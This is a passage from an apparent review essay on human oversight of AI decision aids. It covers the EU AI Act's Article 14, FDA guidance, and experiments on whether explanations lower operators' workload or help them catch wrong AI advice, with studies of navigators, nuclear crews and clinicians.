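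The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, illustrates the difference:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
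| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion over the AI's. If so, operators are least able to correct an AI when they are bad at the task, which is also when an organisation has most reason to buy one.

People may also reject good advice for reasons that have little to do with the case. The In-Mind article *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people want to feel useful, underestimate how accurate the AI is and trust human judgement more than the AI's. Someone who is legally responsible for a decision may feel that simply agreeing with a machine is wrong, even when it would give the best results.

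*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same researchers, covers only generative AI. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all different from those in the earlier work. People again did better with AI than alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

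This time, AI improved people's results more, compared with working alone, when it gave an explanation. That is a reason not to treat the 2024 finding as final, but it's weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors. The comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. People's results would improve even if explanations merely persuaded them to follow a good AI more often. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves.

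Neither analysis separates wrong advice that people accepted from right advice that they rejected. The averages therefore show that operators rarely make full use of a strong AI, but not how well they catch its worst mistakes. The averages also combine very different kinds of explanation, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that the 2024 analysis had too few studies to detect whether explanations work better with some kinds of AI than with others.

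### What European and American law expects of the operator

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page (updated to July 2026), requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in healthcare and law enforcement. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The people who oversee the system must also have certain abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

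Operators must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour. This could help them decide which outputs to check more closely. But an operator can know that a system often fails on a certain kind of case and still be unable to tell whether it has failed on a particular one.

The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 describes as a possible tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much. Awareness may not be enough, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, adds that the duty to enable this awareness falls on the system's provider, although the system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. It also questions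 how anyone could enforce a duty about awareness.

Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using any available interpretation tools, such as explanations. But an operator may interpret an output correctly and still not know whether it is true.

Finally, operators must be free to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system, and they must be able to stop it safely. Without this power, an operator could catch an error but be unable to prevent the harm. However, the American judges had the power to override and often used it badly.

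For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each independently caught 60% of false matches, together they would catch 84%. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because a match that looks convincing to one person is likely to look convincing to the other. The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat it as disproportionate. A case like the one in Detroit could therefore fall outside the rule.

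The organisation using the system also has duties. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), cites Article 26, which requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The guide aims to keep clinical judgement as the primary safeguard for patients, the arrangement that Green distrusts.

That guide, from June 2026, gives August 2026 as the date when the high-risk duties become enforceable. The EU has since postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. A summary by another law firm, Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that fall under EU product-safety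 law.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals recommendations about patients. The guidance applies a test from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Some of this software does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

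Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow human oversight, in addition to meeting the Act's other requirements. Under the American test, by contrast, giving clinicians the chance to review the software's reasoning helps exempt the software from device regulation. The clinician's review then replaces some of the scrutiny that a regulator would otherwise apply, so it matters even more whether clinicians actually carry it out.

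Neither Article 14 nor the American test requires evidence that people catch errors. A supplier could argue that it has met Article 14 by providing clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and an override button. A regulator might reply that oversight isn't effective if operators miss most mistakes, but the article sets no minimum correct rejection rate and no method for measuring one. The American test concerns whether the software is meant to let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation. A clinician may not have time to do so, and may accept a wrong recommendation even after reviewing its basis.

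### Making the institution prove its case

Green wants agencies to supply this evidence before they adopt an algorithm. He calls the approach institutional oversight, and it has two stages.

In the first, the agency explains in writing why it should use the algorithm. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, because better accuracy or supervision wouldn't remove his objections. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most of the decisions that need little judgement, where too much human involvement might make the results worse. People would decide alone where judgement matters a lot and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the remaining cases, they would also decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

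If the plan depends on human oversight, the agency would have to test whether people can provide it. Researchers could begin with laboratory studies of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then study the professionals who would use the system. The agency would adopt the system only if people proved able to supervise it. It would then keep monitoring them, for example by recording how often staff override the algorithm and looking for racial differences. An override rate alone wouldn't show how many errors staff miss, so some researchers favour planting known errors among the real cases.

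In the second stage, the agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. If the system later did harm, people would ask why the agency's leaders had chosen it, as well as whether the operator had been careful enough.

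Green's proposal has weaknesses. A short laboratory test may not reveal how staff will behave after months without a serious error. A council may find a technical report as hard to judge as an official finds an algorithm. Green designed the process for governments, so a private factory or software company would need another body to approve its case. But he puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which has more power than the operator to change the system or stop using it.

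### What an imperfect check can still add

One objection to this view is that operators often know things the system does not. A social worker may have met the family, and a soldier may have heard that a road has reopened. Douer and Meyer themselves conclude that people contribute significantly when they have independent sources of information or choose better actions than the machine. Such knowledge may matter most in unusual cases, which an average over ordinary cases will hardly reflect. Green doesn't want to remove people, and the In-Mind article argues that removing them would give up any chance of a team that outperforms the AI.

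A check can also be worth having even if it misses most errors. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations and 200 are wrong. The operator rejects 60 of the wrong ones (30%) and 98 of the right ones (1%). If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the operator makes things slightly worse. If accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the operator prevents 600 units of harm and causes 98.

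This operator overrides fewer than 2% of the recommendations. If the AI recommended two actions equally often and the operator overrode both equally often, the operator's responsibility would be about 12% under Douer and Meyer's formula. So a person can have little influence over the whole system and still prevent a good deal of harm.

The benefit can disappear, however, if the organisation accepts a worse system because an operator will be checking it. Suppose it buys a cheaper AI that makes 300 errors instead of 200. If the operator still catches 30% of them, 210 errors get through, which is more than the better AI would have made with no operator.

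## Experiments that measured both workload and caught errors

Only a few experiments have measured both workload and caught errors in the same people doing the same task, and most of them use simulated vehicles. Organisations deciding whether to give operators explanations need such experiments. Separate studies might find that one display makes work easier and that a similar one helps people catch errors, but they can't show whether the two benefits occur together.

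### Choosing between two vehicles

The most detailed results come from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, in which operators accept or reject the Recommender's choice between two uninhabited vehicles. The 131 participants were students who could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance. After 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they completed 100 missions with the sparser screen and 100 with the fuller one, in an order that varied between participants. They knew the Recommender was only reasonably reliable. After every mission, they learned whether its choice had been correct and whether their own had been.

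In each set of 100 missions, 25 recommendations were wrong because the Recommender had missed a condition on a vehicle's route, got the effect of one wrong, or done both. The fuller screen showed every error as a missing symbol or a wrong number, such as a 2-minute delay for rain where the map gave 6.

On a tenth of the missions where the recommendation was right, the Recommender made the same kinds of mistake, but the mistakes did not affect which vehicle was better. Tatasciore and colleagues included these missions so that participants could not simply reject Plan A whenever they noticed a discrepancy. Participants had to correct the score and work out whether the correction changed which vehicle was better within 25 seconds.

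About half of the participants also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The table gives the averages for both groups.

| | Sparser screen | Fuller screen | Sparser screen and confidence | Fuller screen and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
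| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Time for correct decisions | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.56 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 4.17 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.29 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.62 |

With the fuller screen, participants accepted more of the right recommendations but rejected almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. In the group without confidence ratings, these rates imply that overall accuracy rose from about 82% to about 87%. Per 100 missions, participants accepted four or five more right recommendations and still accepted about seven wrong ones. The higher hit rate (the share of right recommendations accepted) accounts for both the rise in sensitivity and the stronger tendency to accept.

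Workload fell by 0.25 points in the group without confidence ratings and by 0.31 in the group with them. These drops were statistically significant but small, at 0.16 and 0.20 standard deviations.

Each participant received 50 wrong recommendations over the session, so the experiment would probably have detected a large change in how many they rejected, but it could have missed a change of two or three percentage points.

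The screen exposed every error but did not help people catch more of them, perhaps because it made good advice easier to confirm without making bad advice much easier to refute. It showed the Recommender's calculation, so an operator who found everything in order could accept Plan A with more assurance. An operator looking for an error still had to compare as many as three conditions with the graphs and redo part of the arithmetic. Alternatively, the screen may have made errors easier to find while participants looked for them less. The experiment did not record what participants looked at, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

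Correct decisions became more than a second faster in the group without confidence ratings, so at least those participants did not spend all the time they saved on extra checks. But in nearly four fifths of those correct decisions, participants accepted good advice, so we can infer little from the times about the missions where the Recommender was wrong.

The practice missions, which participants did without the Recommender, offer a rough baseline. Participants chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time and rated their workload at about 4.2. With the Recommender and the sparser screen, they were no more accurate and rated their workload slightly higher. The fuller screen brought workload back down to roughly the practice level. When the Recommender was wrong, participants chose correctly about ten percentage points less often than in practice, which suggests that bad advice misled some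 of them. However, the practice was short and came first, when participants were fresh but inexperienced.

### Easier missions on which people caught fewer errors

The link between workload and caught errors was clearer for the confidence ratings. Tatasciore and colleagues told participants that "highly confident" meant 90% confident and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The ratings matched the Recommender's accuracy. In each set of 100 missions, it was right on 45 of the 50 where it was highly confident and 30 of the 50 where it was somewhat confident.

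On missions where the Recommender was highly confident, participants reported a lower workload (4.18, compared with 4.47 on the others), decided faster and accepted slightly more of the right recommendations. But they rejected only 64% of the wrong ones, compared with 74% when the Recommender was somewhat confident.

That was a sensible way to spend effort, since errors were rarer on these missions. Of the 25 wrong recommendations, 20 came with the lower rating and 5 with the higher one, so the two catch rates imply that participants caught about 18 in total. The group that saw no ratings caught about the same number, so the ratings changed which errors people caught but had little effect on the total.

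Accurate confidence ratings made this possible. If a system is wrong more often than its stated confidence implies, people will relax on missions they should be checking. The fuller screen showed mistakes just as plainly on high-confidence missions as on others, but it did not clearly help participants catch them. Participants rejected 67% of the high-confidence errors with the fuller screen and 62% with the sparser one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

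### Reasons for rerouting a convoy

In the convoy experiment where people received reasons such as dense fog, the explanations helped them catch errors. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports the full results and those of a second experiment.

Each experiment had 60 participants, with 20 in each of three conditions. Every participant guided a convoy of three vehicles through three missions of about half an hour each. In each mission, RoboLeader recommended leaving the planned route six times, and two of those recommendations were wrong. Each participant judged 18 recommendations in total, of which 6 were wrong.

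Participants could tell that a recommendation was wrong from their commander's messages, which might report that a hazard had cleared. But they had to notice these among messages meant for other units. They also watched camera feeds for threats and answered 18 questions per mission about the situation.

In the first experiment, one group saw only the recommendation to change route. Another also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report.

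In the second experiment, everyone's map now showed hazards on the alternative route as well as on the planned one. When RoboLeader gave reasons, it listed every hazard and the weight it had given each one (high, medium or low).

The percentages and the values of d′ and c in the table come from the average number of mistakes in each group, so d′ and c are approximate. The workload ratings are from the NASA-TLX.

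| | Exp. 1: no reason | Exp. 1: reason | Exp. 1: reason and age | Exp. 2: no reason | Exp. 2: reasons | Exp. 2: reasons and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 46% | 81% | 56% | 83% | 85% | 75% |
| Right recommendations accepted | 93% | 91% | 94% | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
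| Mental demand | 75 | 80 | 73 | 84 | 77 | 72 |
| Time pressure | 56 | 62 | 46 | 54 | 51 | 46 |
| Average decision time | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s | 10.9 s | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |

In the first experiment, giving a short reason with RoboLeader's recommendations raised the share of wrong ones that participants rejected from 46% to 81%. Participants who saw reasons accepted almost as many of the right recommendations as those who saw none, so they had not simply become suspicious of RoboLeader. Eight of the 60 participants accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of those eight had seen no reasons.

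The reason probably helped because it told people which hazard to check against the commander's messages.

People caught many more errors, as we would expect if explanations free attention for checking, but the workload measures give no good evidence that the work became easier or harder. Overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly between the groups, and Wright and colleagues describe the direction of the small differences inconsistently. Average decision times did not differ significantly either, nor did pupil size or the number and length of fixations among the 36 people with complete eye-tracking data.

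The participants who saw only the reason caught the most errors, but they rated RoboLeader as less usable than either of the other groups did. They also trusted it significantly less than those who saw the age of the report. Wright and colleagues suggest that this group was examining RoboLeader's recommendations more critically.

The benefit did not recur in the second experiment. People rejected 83% of the wrong recommendations when RoboLeader gave no reasons and 85% when it did. They may have needed the reasons less because the map already showed the hazards on both routes.

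The group without reasons rejected nearly twice the share of wrong recommendations as the corresponding group in the first experiment, but also about four times the share of right ones. Sensitivity was almost the same in the two groups. The extra information on the map seems mainly to have made people more willing to refuse RoboLeader's advice, not better at judging it.

Reasons may have made the work easier in the second experiment. Overall NASA-TLX scores were 67 without reasons, 63 with reasons, and 61 when people also saw how old the reasons were, but these differences were not statistically significant. People who saw reasons had smaller pupils on average than those who did not, a statistically significant difference that usually indicates less mental effort. Yet they rejected no more of RoboLeader's wrong recommendations overall than the group without reasons.

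### When more information makes an explanation worse

Adding the age of the report undid most of the benefit in the first convoy experiment. Wright and colleagues had expected this because they thought too much information would overwhelm people and make them defer to RoboLeader.

Overload probably doesn't explain the result. The addition was a single number at the end of a short message. People who saw it reported less time pressure and frustration than people who saw only the reason, and no higher mental demand. The researchers measured workload on six separate scales, and these differences did not pass the stricter test they set for such comparisons, but they suggest easier work rather than overload.

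More likely, people didn't know what to do with the number. The researchers told them what it meant but not how to use it, and acknowledge that it may have seemed ambiguous. A four-hour-old report of fog might be out of date, or the fog might still be there, so the number didn't show whether the recommendation was right. Some people may then have left the decision to RoboLeader.

The same group did better on questions about objects and people around the convoy than the group that saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues think these participants were probably focusing more on their surroundings and less on the route. If so, their attention went to another part of the job instead of to checking the system's advice. However, they did not find more threats on the camera feeds, so their extra awareness had little practical benefit there.

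A real overload is more plausible in the second experiment, where messages were much longer. People who saw the age of each report detected about 40 threats on average, while those who saw the reasons without the reports' ages detected about 48. People who saw the ages also rejected somewhat fewer wrong recommendations, but the difference was not significant. In the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that Green cites, seeing how a model worked also made it harder for people to correct its errors.

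Researchers could measure transparency's effect on workload more directly. *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency* (Fallon, Blaha and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure of how efficiently a person processes information as a display adds more of it. The paper demonstrates the method with one participant, which is enough to show how it works but not whether transparency usually raises workload.

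### Similar experiments with different results

Several other experiments have used tasks like the choice between two vehicles. Loft and colleagues gave participants a calculator to check the decision aid's advice, but charged them each time they used it. The researchers also varied how much money was at stake in each decision.

When more was at stake, participants verified the advice more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency led them to verify less often, but their decisions were no more accurate and their workload did not change.

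Loft and colleagues count the reduction in verification as a benefit, since people reached equally accurate decisions with fewer paid checks. That is reasonable if the display gave them the information they would otherwise have got from the calculator. But the saved effort did not improve their decisions. If the goal is for operators to catch more errors, an explanation that replaces an existing check is less valuable than one that people use as an additional check.

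*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes four more experiments by overlapping groups of researchers. The most worrying result came from Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), who found that with greater transparency, people rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling it from right advice.

Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants before each set of missions how reliable the automation was. Greater transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when the automation was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suggested that participants did not examine the explanations closely when they expected the advice to be right. The confidence ratings had a similar effect in the later experiment.

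Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) tested whether having other tasks to do changes the benefit of transparency, and Tatasciore and Loft (2024) tested whether time pressure does. In both experiments, transparency made people better at telling right advice from wrong, but mostly because they accepted more of the right advice.

In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people diagnosed anomalies with an AI's help, each in one session with explanations and one without. They performed better with explanations, on a measure that combined the number of correct diagnoses with the time they took. They also had more trust, confidence and awareness of the situation. Dutta and colleagues do not list lower workload among the benefits of explanations, though workload did vary with the AI's accuracy.

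The table compares the effects of greater transparency in these experiments. A dash marks a measure that the available result doesn't cover or doesn't separate from other measures.

| Experiment | Workload | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loft and colleagues (2021) | No change | No gain in overall accuracy | No gain in overall accuracy | – |
| Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) | – | – | Less | Towards accepting |
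| Gegoff and colleagues (2023) | Lower | More when the automation was less reliable | No overall change, but more when the automation was less reliable | – |
| Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) | No change | More | Little or no gain | Towards accepting |
| Tatasciore and Loft (2024) | No change | More | Little or no gain | Towards accepting |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) | Slightly lower | More | No change | Towards accepting |
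| Wright and colleagues, first experiment, reason added | No clear change | No clear change | Much more | Away from accepting |
| Wright and colleagues, second experiment, reasons added | No clear change overall | No clear change | No clear change | Little change |
| Dutta and colleagues (2025) | No reduction listed | – | – | – |

The experiments on choosing vehicles are not fully independent evidence, because the same researchers ran several of them with similar screens. Still, transparency fairly consistently helped people accept good advice more than it helped them reject bad advice.

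### When the decision itself is demanding

The experiments above vary the explanation and measure its effect on workload. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) instead asked whether people rely on an AI differently when a decision demands more mental work.

The 34 participants identified objects in 240 images with varying amounts of visual noise. For each image, they chose one of four answers, then saw the AI's answer and chose again. The AI was right on 80% of the images. In half of the experiment, a heatmap also highlighted the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI's answer.

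The researchers varied workload indirectly, by changing how hard the images were, and estimated it from electrical activity in the brain, recorded by scalp electrodes. Mental effort tends to increase one type of activity at the front of the head and decrease another type further back, and their index compared the two. Software then sorted each person's decisions into low-workload and high-workload groups. For images the researchers had classed in advance as easy or hard, the sorting matched their classification 79% of the time.

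Zhang and colleagues measured overreliance by comparing how often people kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong with how often they switched to the AI's wrong answer. The odds of keeping the right answer were about a tenth as high for high-workload decisions as for low-workload ones. People did not become significantly better at switching when the AI was right. People with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone on the easier decisions, but did worse than the AI alone on the harder ones.

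The measure exaggerates the difference somewhat. It counts a switch from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer as overreliance, but excludes cases where the person keeps their own wrong answer. People start with more wrong answers on hard images, so the measure would fall even if they were equally willing to switch on every image.

Suppose the AI is wrong on ten easy images and ten hard ones, and people always have a 20% chance of switching to its answer. On the easy images, they start with nine right answers and one wrong answer that differs from the AI's. On the hard ones, they start with four right answers, four wrong answers that differ from the AI's, and two that match it. The measure would be 78% on the easy images and 67% on the hard ones, even though people were equally likely to switch on both. That drop would roughly halve the odds, so it could explain part of the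 tenfold difference but probably not all of it.

The result also doesn't show that mental effort itself made people overrely on the AI. Images that take more effort are usually ones people can't recognise, which gives them good reason to consider another opinion. Making the rest of the job easier would not help them identify the object.

Heatmaps had no significant effect on reliance at either level of workload. Zhang and colleagues note that a heatmap often highlights a sensible part of the image even when the AI has misidentified the object. It can draw attention to an aircraft someone had overlooked, but is much less useful for showing that the AI's answer is wrong. The experiment cannot show whether the heatmaps saved effort, because the workload estimates used in the analysis came from people's first decision, before they saw the AI's answer.

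### Lower workload and more caught errors rarely coincide

Explanations sometimes reduce workload, but usually not by enough for these experiments to detect. Of the experiments in the table, overall workload ratings clearly fell only in those by Gegoff and colleagues and by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft. Only one of them has published figures to compare, and the reduction was about a third of a point or less on a ten-point scale. Overall ratings may miss some reductions in workload, since pupil size changed in the second convoy experiment when the NASA-TLX score did not. These experiments provide little evidence that explanations usually make the work harder.

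In the two experiments where workload clearly fell, people did not reject more wrong advice overall. The experiment by Gegoff and colleagues comes closest to showing both lower workload and better error detection, but transparency helped people reject wrong advice only in the missions where the automation was less reliable.

Caught errors increased most in the first convoy experiment, Mercado's experiment and the one with Siemens workers, and workload did not measurably change in any of them. The explanations probably helped by showing people what to check.

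In two other comparisons, workload and caught errors did rise or fall together. When the Recommender was highly confident, people reported less work and caught a smaller share of its errors. When Loft and colleagues raised the stakes, people reported more work and rejected more wrong advice. We would expect both results if careful checking takes effort, but neither comparison tested the effect of an explanation.

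### Why a joint change would not show the cause

Even if an experiment found that an explanation lowered workload and helped people catch more errors, it would not show that the lower workload caused the improvement. Experimenters can attribute both changes to the display because they randomize which display each person sees, or in what order, but they do not randomize workload.

The display could reduce workload and help people catch errors in separate ways. A missing rain symbol might reveal an error, while the neatly arranged scores make the rest of the task easier. People might then notice the missing symbol just as often even if an extra task used up all the effort they had saved.

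Catching errors could also make the work feel easier. Participants in the vehicle experiment learned after each mission whether they had chosen correctly, and people tend to report less workload when they believe they are doing well. A display that helps them choose correctly might therefore lower their workload ratings without reducing their effort.

Averages can also combine changes from different missions. If a display made only the missions with good advice easier, average workload would fall even though people saved no effort on the missions with an error to catch.

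Workload and error detection may even change in different people. Suppose a display lowers workload by two points for half of the operators, who catch no more errors than before. The other half report the same workload as before but reject 20 percentage points more of the wrong advice. On average, workload falls by one point and the correct rejection rate rises by ten percentage points, yet nobody gets both benefits. Researchers would need to look at changes within each person, and even if the two changes were linked there, the link could have another cause. Mediation analysis, which tries to estimate how much of an effect passes through workload, depends on assumptions about such causes.

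The same problem applies when the number of caught errors does not change. In the vehicle experiment, the fuller screen might have made mistakes easier to see but also led people to check less carefully, cancelling out the benefit, or it might have had neither effect.

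## Expert operators and rare errors

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, and they saw wrong advice often. In the vehicle experiment, one recommendation in four was wrong. A trained navigator, control-room operator or doctor may supervise a system that is wrong once in several hundred decisions. Training might help them recognise bad advice whatever the display shows, but a long run of good advice might lead them to stop checking. Researchers have tested explanations on trained staff several times, though usually with far more errors than a good working system would make.

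### Ship navigators and control-room crews

The operator of an autonomous ship may sit on shore, watch how the ship avoids collisions and take over if it runs into trouble. This arrangement assumes that people can understand the ship's situation from a distance, as van de Merwe notes in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023).

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret a collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The system's display had four versions, which showed different amounts of information about its decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

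Navigators had better situation awareness with more transparent displays, and their workload did not rise. Workload did rise in complex traffic, so the measure could detect a harder task. This makes it more believable that the extra information added little mental demand. With enough transparency, navigators understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic.

However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display showed the system's reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where time is short. The researchers had also designed the display with unusual care, observing and interviewing 11 navigators and then developing it in workshops with five, according to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. But the reported results cover awareness, workload and comprehension time, not how many of the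 system's wrong decisions the navigators caught.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three studies by Skraaning and Jamieson of licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. In two of the studies, the displays revealed small automatic functions that control individual parts of the plant. An interlock, for example, might keep a pump from starting until a valve is open. Transparency about these functions appeared to improve the crews' performance.

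In the other study, the automation carried out operating procedures itself and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not appear. One possible reason is that the crews had less use for the information. A crew running the plant needs to know why a pump won't start, but a crew watching automation run it may have no use for that information until something goes wrong. The 2014 meta-analysis of automation found a similar pattern, with greater drawbacks once a system selects the action. But the two studies differed in their displays as well as their automation, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

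These results describe the crews' general performance and don't measure how many of the automation's errors a crew would notice. Experiments that could measure this are hard to run with real operators. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, points out that operators in a realistic scenario can reach a good outcome in many ways, which makes controlled comparisons difficult.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, were also unconvinced by the evidence for the SAT model. They found that designers had applied the model's levels inconsistently, sometimes within a single display. Effects on workload were weak and statistically insignificant, or appeared on only some of the scales.

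The same report discusses an opposite meaning of "transparent", used in some branches of engineering for automation that works so smoothly that people do not notice it. Hiding reliable automation can also free an operator's attention, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger. An automatic function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down, and emails between its developers and the regulator show that it was deliberately hidden from pilots. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

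The pilots were trained professionals facing a very rare failure. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* notes that the research literature lacks accounts of real crews' experiences with different kinds of transparency. The crashes are a strong argument against hiding automation, but we cannot tell from them how much an explanation would have helped.

### Clinicians and a biased model

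Medical experiments have larger samples, and researchers can score each answer. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

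Each clinician judged two patients without help and six with an AI's ratings. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One such model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used. With a biased model, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density in an elderly patient.

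Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without the heatmap and 4.4 points with it. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without the heatmap and 9.1 points with it.

The heatmap therefore recovered about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a benefit of about seven points to a harm of nearly three. The main outcome was accuracy across the three diagnoses, which is not quite the same as a correct rejection rate, and the researchers did not report workload as an outcome.

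Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to show. A doctor who sees a highlighted bone has to realise that the model is using it as a sign of age, and that the model's pneumonia rating therefore deserves little weight. This takes knowledge of how such models fail, which medical training does not necessarily provide.

### Marked regions and comparison images

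Another experiment, published in 2024, compared two kinds of explanation among 220 physicians in the United States. Of these, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters were residents, who are still in specialist training.

Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays, examining each one before seeing advice from a simulated AI. The advice was wrong for two of the eight. Some physicians saw a box around the region that had led to the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, to compare with the patient's.

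| | Box around the region | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnosis when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time on the advice when the AI was right | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time on the advice when the AI was wrong | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

The boxes helped physicians use good advice. When the advice was wrong, physicians reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time with either explanation, and the small difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Physicians spent about four seconds less on wrong advice with the boxes, but the boxes did not help them catch more errors.

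But time is only a rough guide to effort, and the experimenters did not ask for workload ratings. They also had no group without explanations, so the results cannot show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

The researchers calculated how quickly physicians came to agree with the AI and called this "simple trust", which they interpret as relying on the AI without verifying its advice. Simple trust was higher with the boxes, even when the AI was wrong. But a box takes less time to read than a second X-ray, so physicians could agree faster, and score higher, even if they checked the patient's image just as well.

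Physicians overcame wrong advice much more often in some cases than in others. When the AI mistook pneumonia for congestion in the lungs' veins, 24 of 45 physicians still gave the right diagnosis, but only 8 of 58 did when it suggested a lung nodule in a patient with a broken rib. The fracture was hard to see regardless of the advice, since barely half of the physicians diagnosed it even when the AI pointed it out.

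Radiologists had a better sense than the other physicians of which advice was useful. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated correct advice 1.23 points higher than incorrect advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.39 points higher. This is some evidence that expertise helps people recognise bad advice, although someone can find advice unhelpful and still fail to find the right answer.

Experience also gave some protection in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can do much worse when the advice is bad,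 but it did not compare explanations.

### Written explanations for doctors

Boxes and heatmaps show where to look but give no reasons. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested an AI that gave its reasons in words. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

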